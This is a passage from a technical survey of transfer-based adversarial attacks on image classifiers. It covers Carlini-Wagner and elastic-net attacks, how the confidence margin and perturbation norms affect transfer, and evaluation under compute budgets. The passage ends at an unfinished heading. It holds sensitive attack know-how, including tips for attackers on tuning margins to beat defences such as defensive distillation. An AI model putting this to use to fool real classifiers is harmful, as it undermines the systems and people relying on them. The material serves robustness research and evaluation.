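DeepFool works only for untargeted attacks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that for neural networks it is a heuristic that is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

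### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found much closer adversarial examples. In untargeted attacks on Inception v3, their L2 attack, usually called C&W, needed an average perturbation of 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool. (All perturbation sizes in this section use pixel values from 0 to 1.)

For a chosen class t, the attack solves

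minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ(x′) − zₜ(x′), −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation δ small. The second falls as the chosen class's score rises relative to the highest score among the other classes, until the chosen class leads by the confidence margin κ. After that, h stays at −κ, and the attack can lower the objective only by shrinking δ. To keep pixel values valid without clipping, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w, which can take any value.

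The constant c sets the exchange rate between distance and logits. If c is too small, the optimiser prefers an image that is close to the original but still correctly classified. Carlini and Wagner therefore choose c by binary search:

1. Run the optimiser with some value of c.
2. If the chosen class reaches the required lead, try a smaller c. Otherwise try a larger one.
3. Repeat, and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

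A linear surrogate shows how c and κ interact. Let the chosen class trail by 6 logits, and let each unit of distance in the best direction recover 4 of them, so the boundary is 1.5 away. For a perturbation of length s, the attack minimises

s² + c · max(6 − 4s, −κ).

The best length is s = 2c until the second term reaches its floor. With κ = 0 and c = 0.5, the perturbation has length 1 and the class still trails by 2. Still with κ = 0, any c of at least 0.75 gives a length of 1.5, which puts the image on the boundary. With κ = 10, the perturbation must be 4 units long to reach the floor, so c must be at least 2.

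On a real network, setting c higher than the attack needs makes the perturbation larger. Carlini and Wagner found on MNIST that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, where the perturbations grew with c. According to them, a large c makes the first steps greedy, so the optimiser changes the logits without accounting for the distance.

### The elastic-net attack

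Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, added a penalty on the L1 norm:

minimise c · h(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂².

With β = 0 this is the C&W objective. The L1 penalty favours changing fewer pixels, but its slope jumps at zero, so ordinary gradient methods have trouble with it. EAD therefore takes a gradient step on the other two terms and then shrinks the perturbation. A pixel within β of its original value returns to that value, and every other pixel moves towards its original value by β. With the paper's usual β of 0.001, a change of 0.0004 becomes 0 and a change of 0.03 becomes 0.029.

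EAD searches for c the same way C&W does. Of all the successful images it finds, it keeps the one with the smallest L1 norm or the smallest combined penalty, depending on the version.

### Two boundaries that nearly coincide

With κ = 0, these attacks end at the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is somewhere else. Suppose that the target is also linear near the image from the C&W example. Its boundary is at distance b and makes an angle θ with the surrogate's. The attack moves straight towards the surrogate's boundary, so only a fraction cos θ of the movement brings the image closer to the target's. To cross the target's boundary, the perturbation needs a length of b / cos θ. Each unit of length is worth 4 logits on the surrogate, so the attacker needs a margin of

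κ = 4 · (b / cos θ − 1.5),

or zero if this is negative. The table gives the required length, with the required κ in brackets.

| Angle between boundaries | Target's boundary at 1.35 | At 1.5 | At 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.37 (0) | 1.52 (0.1) | 1.68 (0.7) |
| 30° | 1.56 (0.2) | 1.73 (0.9) | 1.91 (1.6) |
| 60° | 2.70 (4.8) | 3.00 (6.0) | 3.30 (7.2) |

An attack with κ = 0 produces a perturbation of length 1.5 and fools the target in only one of the nine cases, the one where the target's boundary is both closer and nearly parallel to the surrogate's. If the two boundaries are equally far away, any nonzero angle between them keeps the example from reaching the target's boundary. If the angle is 10 degrees and the target's boundary is 10% farther away, the perturbation has to be about 12% longer than it would to fool the surrogate alone.

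Real networks can need much more than that. Szegedy and colleagues stretched their MNIST perturbations to about 1.6 times the original length, and more than half of the examples still failed to fool the second network.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived the same cosine from the loss. If the target's loss J_g is locally linear and the attack uses an L2 budget, a transferred perturbation raises that loss by

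ε · ‖∇J_g‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A white-box attack with the same budget would achieve ε · ‖∇J_g‖₂. In their tests on handwritten eights and nines, transfer attacks did come closer to the white-box error when the gradients were better aligned.

Demontis and colleagues also argued that attacks that maximise confidence within a budget transfer better than attacks that seek the minimum distance, but make larger changes. They supported this with a diagram and earlier work, and did not compare the two kinds of attack experimentally.

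The margin κ is a difference between logits, so its values aren't comparable across surrogates. Multiplying all of a surrogate's logits by 100 wouldn't change its predicted labels, but every κ in the table would have to be 100 times larger to have the same effect.

### Raising the margin on MNIST

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner tested how κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The transfer rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

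They then replaced the target with a network protected by defensive distillation. This defence trains a network on the class probabilities predicted by an earlier copy, dividing the logits by a large temperature during training. The division is dropped at test time, which makes the logits so large that the gradients usually round to zero. The defence had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

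The transferred examples reached 100% success at κ = 40 without using gradients from the distilled network. The larger margin needed for this target fits the two-boundary picture, since the white-box C&W attack had to move images farther to fool distilled MNIST networks (2.2 on average) than ordinary ones (1.76).

Chen and colleagues repeated the distillation test with a randomly chosen wrong class for each image, and counted an attack as successful only if the target predicted that class. The EAD results here are for the version that minimises the combined penalty. The L2 sizes are averages over the examples that transferred.

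| κ | C&W transfer rate | C&W size (L2) | EAD transfer rate | EAD size (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

The same distilled network resisted almost 99% of the transferred C&W examples made with κ = 0, but only about 13% of those made with κ = 40. An evaluator who used only κ = 0 would therefore have overestimated its robustness to transfer attacks.

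These gains came with large perturbations. In the C&W attack with κ = 40, the most-changed pixel moved by 0.92 on average, nearly the full range from black to white. Mądry and colleagues had allowed only 0.3 on the same dataset. An attacker with a limit like that couldn't set κ so high.

The perturbation sizes at κ = 0 are misleading because so few examples transferred. The C&W average was 1.97 over all the examples that fooled the surrogate, almost twice the average for those that also fooled the target. The few that transferred probably came from images that were already close to the decision boundary in both models. Raising κ from 0 to 40 therefore made the typical perturbation about two and a half times as long, not five times.

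Past a certain point, raising κ reduces the transfer rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the optimiser then fails to find any image that reaches the required margin on the surrogate. This differs from the overfitting seen with too many steps, where the attack keeps making progress on the surrogate.

The two attacks also produce perturbations of different sizes at the same κ. At κ = 20, C&W transfers more often than EAD, but its perturbations have a larger average L2 size. EAD with κ = 25 has an average L2 size of 3.45, close to the 3.32 of C&W with κ = 20, and it transfers 58.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for C&W. However, EAD changes its most-altered pixel more, by 0.83 compared with 0.75.

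The same experiment included I-FGSM and its L1 and L2 counterparts, which transferred less than 2% of the time. Chen and colleagues attributed this to the lack of a κ parameter. But they had also searched for the smallest ε that fooled the surrogate on each image, which turned a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-distance one. The result is therefore little evidence of how well I-FGSM transfers with a full budget.

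### The opposite ranking on ImageNet

In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) made adversarial examples from 1,000 photographs on 18 ImageNet models and tested all 306 pairs of surrogate and target. Among untargeted attacks, FGSM transferred best, followed by I-FGSM, EAD and C&W. Raising κ helped EAD, but it still transferred far less well than I-FGSM.

This time I-FGSM had budgets of 0.1 to 0.3, well above the usual 16/255, or 0.063. The perturbations from C&W are tiny by comparison. In Chen and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception v3 with κ = 0, they had an average L2 size of 0.705. Changing all 268,203 values of an Inception v3 image by 0.1 gives an L2 size of

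0.1 · √268,203 ≈ 52.

Even the usual budget allows about 32. Su and colleagues used larger values of κ, and I-FGSM doesn't fill its whole budget, so the difference in their experiment was smaller than the difference between these figures, but probably still large enough to affect the ranking.

Su and colleagues also include examples that failed on the surrogate in their transfer rate, which penalises a high κ. With κ = 40, targeted attacks on one small MobileNet almost never reached the required lead, although the perturbations needed to fool that network were among the smallest. They explain that the range of the logits differs between networks, so a fixed lead is harder to reach on some than on others.

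### What remains when the sizes are similar

In *TREND*, Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020) reported perturbation sizes alongside transfer rates, which allows a rough comparison. They trained ten copies of each network from different random starting weights and transferred examples between the copies. PGD ran for 40 steps with ε = 8/255. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Each cell gives the transfer rate among examples that fooled the surrogate, with the average L2 perturbation size in brackets.

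| Network | PGD | DeepFool | C&W, κ = 0 | C&W, κ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 89.9% (1.41) | 5.5% (0.41) | 3.9% (0.18) | 82.9% (0.99) |
| VGG-11, SGD | 58.6% (1.57) | 15.8% (0.69) | 6.3% (0.30) | 95.1% (1.19) |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 98.2% (1.43) | 3.7% (0.28) | 3.1% (0.14) | 25.1% (0.27) |
| VGG-11, Adam | 51.8% (1.45) | 2.2% (0.34) | 1.9% (0.23) | 5.9% (0.37) |

On the SGD-trained ResNet-18, PGD beat C&W with κ = 0 by 86 points, but its perturbations were eight times as long. Raising κ to 30 cut the gap to 7 points, and C&W's perturbations were still shorter than PGD's. On the SGD-trained VGG-11, C&W with κ = 30 beat PGD by 36 points.

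The paper has six such SGD settings, three networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Averaged over all six, PGD transferred 76.3% of the time, C&W with κ = 30 transferred 76.6% of the time, and C&W with κ = 0 only 4.8%. Measured in L2, C&W therefore transferred about as well as PGD once it had to go well past the boundary.

The answer changes if the attacker's limit is on the largest change to any pixel. PGD never changed a pixel by more than 0.031, while the largest pixel change in the C&W examples with κ = 30 averaged 0.097. Most of those examples would have exceeded PGD's limit. A fair test would run both attacks under the same limit, or scale and clip the C&W perturbations to fit it, but these experiments did neither.

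The L2 size of a perturbation doesn't determine by itself how well it transfers. On the Adam-trained ResNet-18, DeepFool and C&W with κ = 30 made perturbations of almost the same L2 size, but C&W transferred 25.1% of the time and DeepFool 3.7%. DeepFool took a less direct route to the decision boundary, while C&W went well past it. The C&W perturbations were also more concentrated, with a largest pixel change of 0.033 against 0.006 for DeepFool, so the two were matched in only one norm. Ravikumar and colleagues advise against using DeepFool for transfer, because making its examples more confident would defeat its purpose.

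C&W's loss is probably not the main cause of its weak transfer at κ = 0. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a margin loss transferred almost as well as cross-entropy with the same budget. The choice of loss made more difference in Mądry and colleagues' experiment with adversarially trained models, but both differences were much smaller than the one between κ = 0 and κ = 30 on the SGD-trained networks.

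Using one κ for every surrogate can cause problems, as the Adam-trained networks in the table show. A margin of 30 took a perturbation of 0.99 on the ResNet-18 trained with SGD but only 0.27 on the one trained with Adam, probably because the Adam-trained network has larger logits, which make that margin easier to reach.

This may also explain why Ravikumar and colleagues concluded, in the same paper, that examples transfer well from SGD-trained to Adam-trained models but not the other way round. With C&W and κ = 30, examples made on the SGD-trained ResNet-18 fooled the Adam-trained one 88.3% of the time, but only 14.9% transferred in the opposite direction. With PGD, which has the same budget on both surrogates, the rates were 91.6% and 95.3%, so the gap was small and reversed. On the two VGG networks, PGD examples still transferred better from SGD to Adam, but the gap was 12 to 13 points,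 compared with 50 to 81 for C&W.

An attacker using C&W for transfer should therefore not copy κ from another paper. It is safer to raise κ on their own surrogate until the perturbation reaches the largest permitted size or the optimiser starts failing to reach the required lead. An evaluator who reports a transfer rate for C&W should also report κ and the resulting perturbation size, measured in the same norm as the attacker's limit.

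## Choice of norm and size of the perturbation

The limit on a perturbation consists of a norm and a size, ε, and ε means little without the norm. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an ε of 1 allows every possible image under L∞, but under L1 it allows only as much total change as moving a single value from 0 to 1. The norm also affects the direction of each step, because it determines whether changing every pixel a little works better than changing a few pixels a lot.

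### The best single step under each norm

Near the original image, a small perturbation δ changes the surrogate's loss by about

g · δ = Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where g is the gradient. The best single step is the δ within the budget that makes this sum largest.

- Under L∞, the best step is the FGSM step, ε · sign(g), and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₁.
- Under L2, the sum equals ‖g‖₂ · ‖δ‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and δ. It is largest when δ points along the gradient. The step is ε · g/‖g‖₂, and the loss rises by ε‖g‖₂.
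- Under L1, a unit of change costs the same wherever the attacker spends it, so all of ε should go to the value with the steepest gradient. The loss rises by ε · maxᵢ|gᵢ|.

The L2 step is the fast gradient method (FGM), which *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) describes as the version of FGSM for an L2 bound. An L0 budget limits only how many values change, so a second limit is needed on how much each one can change. The best step then changes the values with the largest gradient magnitudes by the full amount allowed.

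Take a surrogate with three input values, the gradient g = (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 1:

| Norm | Step | Rise in the surrogate's loss | L2 length of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (1, −1, 1) | 4.5 | 1.73 |
| L2 | (0.94, −0.31, 0.16) | 3.20 | 1 |
| L1 | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 |

The L∞ step raises the loss most because it is the longest. If it were shortened to length 1, it would raise the loss by only 2.60, less than either of the other two steps.

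Now apply the same three steps to targets with other gradients:

| Target's gradient | L∞ step | L2 step | L1 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2, 1) | 4 | 1.72 | 1 |
| (0, −2, 1) | 3 | 0.78 | 0 |
| (1, 2, 1) | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |

The first target's gradient has the same signs as the surrogate's but different sizes. The L∞ step uses only the signs, so it does as well on this target as any L∞ step could. It would beat the L1 and L2 steps even if it were shortened to length 1. The second target does not depend on the one value that the L1 step changes, so that step has no effect. The third target's gradient has the opposite sign from the surrogate's at the second value, and the L∞ step loses as much there as it gains from the other two values.

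Which norm transfers best therefore depends on what the surrogate and target models have in common, and can't be determined from the algebra alone. If their gradients match in sign at most entries but differ in size, an L∞ step loses little in transfer. If the gradients match only at a few important pixels, a step concentrated on those pixels is safer.

### Projection

An iterative attack takes many such steps and projects the perturbation back into the budget after any step that leaves it. The projection depends on the norm. The example starts from the perturbation (3, −1, 0.5), with ε = 2.5 for the first three norms and one coordinate allowed to change for L0.

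| Norm | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Cut every change to at most ε | (2.5, −1, 0.5) |
| L2 | Multiply the whole perturbation by ε/‖δ‖₂ | (2.34, −0.78, 0.39) |
| L1 | Shrink every change by the same amount λ, stopping at zero | (2.25, −0.25, 0) |
| L0 | Keep the largest changes and undo the rest | (3, 0, 0) |

For L1, the attacker picks the λ that makes the absolute changes add up to ε. Here λ is 0.75, which reduces the third change to zero. L2 projection keeps the direction of the perturbation, while the other three projections alter it.

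Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Under L∞, this only narrows the range of each value, so clipping is still an exact projection. Under L1, clipping after the projection gives a permitted image but leaves part of the budget unused. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, handle both limits at once by shrinking each change by λ, clipping it to its permitted range, and searching for the λ at which the total fits the budget.

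They also tested limiting the change to individual pixels only after the attack had finished. In white-box tests, this lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points compared with enforcing the limit at every step, because the attack could not make up for the removed change in other pixels. Clipping finished L2 or L1 examples to fit an L∞ limit would probably cause a similar loss, though its size on a transfer target is unknown.

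### Why equal numbers are not equal budgets

For an image with N values, the norms of any perturbation satisfy

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √N · ‖δ‖∞ and ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ N · ‖δ‖∞.

The upper limits apply when every value changes by the same amount. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. The usual L∞ budgets therefore permit the following sizes in the other two norms:

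| L∞ budget | Largest L2 length | Largest L1 size |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 2,361 |
| 8/255 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 9,445 |

No L2 budget allows exactly the same perturbations as an L∞ budget of 16/255. An L2 budget of 24.3 allows all of them, but it also allows a 14 × 14 square of pixels to be turned from black to white. To prevent any pixel value from changing by more than 16/255, the L2 budget would have to be 0.063, which allows almost no perturbation.

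Researchers can at least match the maximum L2 length that the L∞ and L2 budgets allow. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) pairs an L∞ budget of 3/255 with an L2 budget of 5 (the exact conversion is 4.6) and reports that the resulting perturbations were about equally long in practice.

Comparing L2 and L∞ attacks without converting their budgets to a common scale can mislead. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defence against L2 attacks of 64/255 and L∞ attacks of 8/255. It calls the L2 attacker structurally weaker at comparable nominal budgets, because an L2 limit spreads the change over all pixels. But on a 224 × 224 image, the L∞ budget permits a perturbation with 48 times the L2 length, and this difference is enough to explain the result. Spread evenly, an L2 length of 64/255 would change each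 colour value by about a sixth of one brightness level.

A direct comparison of norms for transfer has the same problem. In *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models*, Idika and Akturk (2021) ran 40 combinations of attack and norm on 500 CIFAR-10 images and transferred the examples between three small convolutional networks. L∞ versions generally fooled the targets more often than L2 and L1 versions of the same attack. The three most successful attacks were the L∞ versions of FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD.

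Idika and Akturk set ε to 1.0 for every norm. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which apparently ranged from 0 to 1 because the paper's preprocessing divides them by 255. An L∞ budget of 1.0 therefore imposes no limit and allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 55, while the L2 attacks were limited to 1. The L1 attacks could change each value by an average of only a twelfth of a brightness level.

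The paper states that its attack software searches for the smallest perturbation that works, which could have kept the L∞ examples well below their limit, but it doesn't report the perturbation sizes. However, the L∞ examples scored lower on structural similarity (SSIM), which measures how closely two images match in brightness, contrast and structure, so they had probably changed more. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the size.

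### L2 length under a fixed L∞ limit

Two attacks with the same L∞ budget can also differ greatly in size, because the budget limits only the largest change. I-FGSM with short steps, for example, leaves many pixels far from the edge. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, asked how much of the difference in transfer between attacks comes from this. They measured length by the root mean square error,

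RMSE = ‖δ‖₂ / √N,

which doesn't depend on image size. On the 0–255 scale with ε = 16, it can be at most 16. FGSM reaches that maximum, apart from pixels near black or white. PGD typically reached about 7, and the versions with momentum or a look-ahead about 12.

The experiments used four surrogates, nine targets (three adversarially trained) and 1,000 ImageNet images. The seven attacks differed only in how they turned gradients into updates. One used plain gradient steps, two used momentum, and the other four were based on methods for training networks, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each value separately.

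1. They stopped every attack when the surrogate's loss reached the same value. The attacks with longer perturbations transferred better, with one small exception, and the order was similar on all four surrogates.
2. They added a reward for length to the loss and again stopped at the same cross-entropy. Every attack transferred better than before.
3. They tuned the attacks so that all of them ended with an RMSE of 15. The transfer rates became nearly equal for almost all attacks on each surrogate.

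In the first experiment, the momentum attack produced the shortest perturbations and transferred worst, although it usually transfers better than plain iterative attacks. A likely reason is that it reached the required loss early, before its perturbations had grown. The second experiment is the best evidence that length itself affects transfer, since the attack and the surrogate's loss stayed the same.

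In the third experiment, all seven attacks followed the ordinary gradient of the same loss, and their perturbations had an RMSE of 15 out of a possible 16. At that size, nearly every pixel is close to its limit, so the attacks could differ almost only in the signs of their changes. The result therefore doesn't show that matching the perturbations' length would remove the differences between attacks that change the input, the loss or the surrogate.

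Zhang and colleagues also found that transfer correlated highly with the perturbation's L2 length when they varied the steps of I-FGSM, and similarly with its L1 length. But length can't fully explain transfer, since I-FGSM can transfer better than FGSM.

*Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives a different kind of counterexample. Confining the perturbation to part of the image, such as a central square, lowered its average L2 norm and raised its largest change, yet a large portion of the examples still transferred. However, the experiment started with examples already known to transfer, so it is weaker evidence about typical ones.

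*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao and colleagues) allows a broader check, with 24 attacks run on ResNet-50 under the same L∞ budget of 16/255. It reports the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 · log₁₀(255/RMSE). The RMSE derived from it is approximate because an average PSNR doesn't convert exactly into an average RMSE. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, and higher values mean a more visible change.

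| Attack | RMSE, calculated from PSNR | LPIPS | Transfer to DenseNet-121 | Transfer to a vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 10.0 | 0.175 | 79.6% | 21.2% |
| Diverse inputs (DI) | 10.2 | 0.176 | 99.0% | 36.9% |
| AA | 11.9 | 0.246 | 61.8% | 26.1% |
| PI-FGSM | 12.8 | 0.303 | 92.1% | 33.3% |
| MI-FGSM | 14.6 | 0.290 | 85.7% | 31.4% |
| CDA | 15.7 | 0.337 | 99.2% | 82.1% |

DI and PGD produced perturbations of almost the same length, but DI's transfer rate to DenseNet-121 was 19 points higher. DI averaged gradients over five transformed copies of the image at each step, so its advantage came from more computation and a better perturbation direction. PI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM with shorter perturbations. AA, which attacks the surrogate's internal features, produced longer perturbations than PGD but transferred less well to DenseNet-121.

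Perturbation length therefore explains a good part of the differences in transfer among attacks that follow the same gradient, but much less of the differences among attacks that compute the gradient in different ways. If a new method makes longer perturbations than its baseline, the two must be compared at equal length before any improvement can be attributed to the direction of the perturbation. Length also matters outside the laboratory, since *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found a correlation above 0.8 between L2 length and misclassification by commercial services.

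### Visibility under the same limit

A budget is supposed to keep the change hard to notice, but 16/255 does this better for some attacks than for others. Zhao and colleagues measured visibility with PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, FID (which compares the statistics of two sets of images) and a measure of colour difference. Almost all of the 23 transfer attacks made more visible changes than PGD. The pattern was the same with a budget of 8/255.

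SSIM and PSNR don't always rank attacks the same way. RFA, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate, had a better SSIM than PGD (0.751 against 0.714) but one of the worst PSNR values. Its perturbations are smooth, so they change many pixels by a lot while leaving edges and textures mostly intact.

The researchers also asked ten graduate students to compare 3,000 pairs of adversarial images made from ten photographs. The students rated the images from generator-based attacks lowest in quality. These attacks were also among those that transferred best, and the paper concludes that there may be a trade-off between stealth and transfer. DI is an exception. It was about as visible as PGD on every measure except FID, so an attack can transfer much better without a more visible perturbation.

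### L2 attacks at known lengths

These lengths help in reading a better comparison of L∞ and L2. Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *An Intermediate-level Attack Framework on The Basis of Linear Regression*, used the same ResNet-50 surrogate, the same ten targets and the same 5,000 images for both norms. Every model classified all the images correctly beforehand. I-FGSM and LinBP ran for 100 steps, so neither was short of steps to fill its budget. LinBP makes the surrogate more linear when computing gradients, and ILA++ refines finished I-FGSM examples by changing the surrogate's internal features further. These are the average transfer rates:

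| Attack | L∞ 8/255 | L∞ 16/255 | L2 5 | L2 10 | L2 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.5% | 48.4% | 26.2% | 52.1% | 68.3% |
| LinBP | 52.7% | 82.1% | 41.6% | 77.0% | 91.7% |
| ILA++ | 63.4% | 88.6% | 46.3% | 74.8% | 87.7% |

With I-FGSM, an L2 budget of 15 beat an L∞ budget of 16/255 by 20 points, although the L∞ budget permits L2 lengths up to 24.3. Guo and colleagues don't report the actual L2 length of the L∞ perturbations. Chen, Tao and colleagues give an RMSE of 7 for PGD, which corresponds to an L2 length of about 11. At that length, the L∞ attack would be better compared with the L2 budget of 10, and the two norms would be nearly equal. The RMSE of 10 calculated from Zhao and colleagues' data corresponds to a length of about 15, which would leave the L2 attack 20 points ahead. The estimate of 15 is probably closer, since a run of 100 steps can use more of the budget.

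L2 steps may thus point in better directions for their length, but they don't limit how much any single pixel changes. An attacker with a strict L∞ limit couldn't use the resulting examples as they are.

The table also shows that L2 and L∞ budgets that are equally effective for one attack may not be for another. With I-FGSM, an L2 budget of 5 worked about as well as an L∞ budget of 8/255, but with ILA++ the L∞ budget did 17 points better. An L2 budget of 15 did much better than an L∞ budget of 16/255 with I-FGSM, but slightly worse with ILA++.

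The ranking of attacks seems to change less between norms than their success rates do. In *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025), the same two attacks came first and second under both norms against targets that try to clean the image before processing it. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that its attack also beat the baselines with an L2 budget of 20 and the image-and-text model CLIP as surrogate. Both papers tested their own methods, and the second paper's baselines did much better with a ResNet-50 surrogate than with CLIP.

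### Changing only some of the pixels

L1 and L0 budgets favour perturbations that change few pixels, and fewer studies examine how well these transfer. For L0, Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, attacked ResNet-50 by changing roughly 10–13% of the pixels and tested the examples on five convolutional networks and five transformers. The first four attacks below follow the surrogate's gradients for each image. The last two train a generator, and Density Feedback Control (DFC) is the paper's own method for adjusting the number of changed pixels during that training.

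| Attack | Pixels changed | Surrogate success | Convolutional targets | Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD₀ | 10.0% | 100% | 18.8% | 6.9% |
| sPGD (better version) | 10.0% | 99.95% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| SparseFool | 12.9% | 100% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| GreedyFool | 12.7% | 100% | 15.6% | 5.9% |
| GPG | 11.7% | 80.7% | 33.0% | 9.1% |
| GPG with DFC | 10.8% | 83.1% | 42.1% | 13.5% |

The gradient-based attacks fooled the surrogate almost every time but seldom fooled the targets. Song and Jung attribute this to overfitting, but the perturbations' small size could be another reason. The paper sets ε to 10/255. If that limit applied to every attack, changing a tenth of the pixels would produce an L2 norm of at most 4.8, a fifth of what the usual dense budget permits.

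The generators' lead depended on how the budget was enforced. GPG met its density limit only on average, changing more pixels in some images than in others. When Song and Jung counted an attack as successful only if it changed at most 10% of that image's pixels, GPG's average success rate over all ten targets was 8.0%, below PGD₀'s 12.8% and sPGD's 13.6%. More than 60% of GPG's perturbations had exceeded the limit. With DFC, the generators regained the lead.

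Recent work on L1 is mostly about white-box attacks. Shirian and colleagues gave ImageNet attacks a total L1 budget of 20, enough to change 20 values from 0 to 1, and then capped the change to any one value. With a cap of 4/255, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use the whole budget, yet a standard L1 attack on ResNet-50 still succeeded 85.0% of the time, compared with 89.0% without the cap. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, attacks with caps of at most 32/255 kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success rate.

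L1 attacks therefore don't need to be as concentrated as the best single step. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared two attacks with nearly the same norm and found that concentration also depends on the algorithm. These papers don't test whether spreading out an L1 perturbation helps it transfer. The three-value example gives a reason to expect that it does, because a spread-out perturbation depends less on any single value, which might have little effect on the target.

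### Judging transfer by the distortion needed

Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, propose measuring how large a perturbation must be to fool the target, instead of fixing the size and counting successes. They object that the success rate favors attacks that make larger perturbations than necessary. A robust surrogate forces the attack to make large perturbations, which fool weaker targets even if the direction is poor.

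Their procedure keeps only the direction of the surrogate's perturbation. It stretches or shrinks the perturbation until the target's answer changes, and records the RMSE at that point. Plotting the share of images fooled against RMSE gives a curve that covers every budget at once. To summarise it, they compare the average RMSE of the transfer attack with two references, both measured on the same target:

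score = (query-based average − transfer average) / (query-based average − white-box average)

A score of 1 means that the transfer attack is as good as a white-box attack, and a negative score means that it is worse than the query-based reference attacks, which send the target 2,000 queries. For example, if the query-based attacks need an average RMSE of 9 and the white-box attack needs 1, a transfer attack that needs 5 scores 0.5, and one that needs 17 scores −1.

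The experiments used 100 ImageNet images and 48 models, and left out surrogates with architectures similar to the target's. When each image got its best surrogate, the average scores were:

| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| DI | 0.52 |
| PGD | 0.29 |
| I-FGSM | 0.29 |
| DeepFool | 0.03 |

DeepFool stops at the surrogate's decision boundary, but this did not put it at a disadvantage here, because the procedure lengthens every perturbation until it fools the target. DeepFool still came last by a wide margin, which suggests that its directions also transfer less well on average. However, it did better than DI on images that needed only a small perturbation.

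The researchers also varied the L∞ budget ε used to compute the perturbation's direction and found that it made a negligible difference once they had rescaled the result. For the three transfer attacks they tested, ε therefore mainly set the perturbation's length and hardly changed its direction.

With a randomly chosen surrogate, DI's average score fell to −0.16. For one photograph of a computer mouse, DI needed an RMSE of 5.6 with the best surrogate, 35.9 with a random one and 87.8 with the worst. An L∞ budget of 16 limits the RMSE to at most 16, so an ordinary test with that budget would count the last two as failures. Such images weigh heavily in an average of distortions, so it is worth looking at the whole curve as well as the score.

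The reference attacks affect the score's value but not the ranking of transfer attacks on a single target, because every transfer attack is scored against the same reference attacks. A more serious limitation is that finding the exact point where the target's answer changes requires access to the target. Maho and colleagues note that a few queries give a good estimate, but an attacker who can't send any must still choose the perturbation's length in advance. Someone testing their own model doesn't have this problem, and can read the transfer rate at any L2 budget from the same curve.

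## Cost per iteration and attacks under a fixed computing budget

Two attacks that both run for ten steps can differ in cost by a factor of 40, because some compute dozens of gradients before each move. Let B be the number of gradient computations an attacker can afford per image, and c the number an attack uses at each step. The attack can then take

T = B/c

steps. The table shows what B = 200 pays for. The last column gives αT/ε, the distance the steps could cover divided by the perturbation budget, for the usual ε = 16/255 and steps of 1.6/255.

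| c | Example | Steps | αT/ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MI-FGSM on one surrogate | 200 | 20 |
| 4 | MI-FGSM on four surrogates together | 50 | 5 |
| 20 | MI-FGSM with each gradient averaged over 20 copies of the image | 10 | 1 |

An untargeted momentum attack gains little after about ten steps. With a budget of 200 gradient computations, taking 200 steps with one gradient each would therefore waste most of the computation, and ten steps with 20 gradients each are probably a better use of it. A targeted attack needs far more than ten steps. If it needs at least 100, the same budget allows at most two gradients per step.

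Combining techniques also multiplies the number of gradients needed per step. An attack that uses four surrogates, 20 copies of the image and two gradients per copy has c = 4 × 20 × 2 = 160, so a budget of 200 gradients allows only one step.

### What averaging can remove

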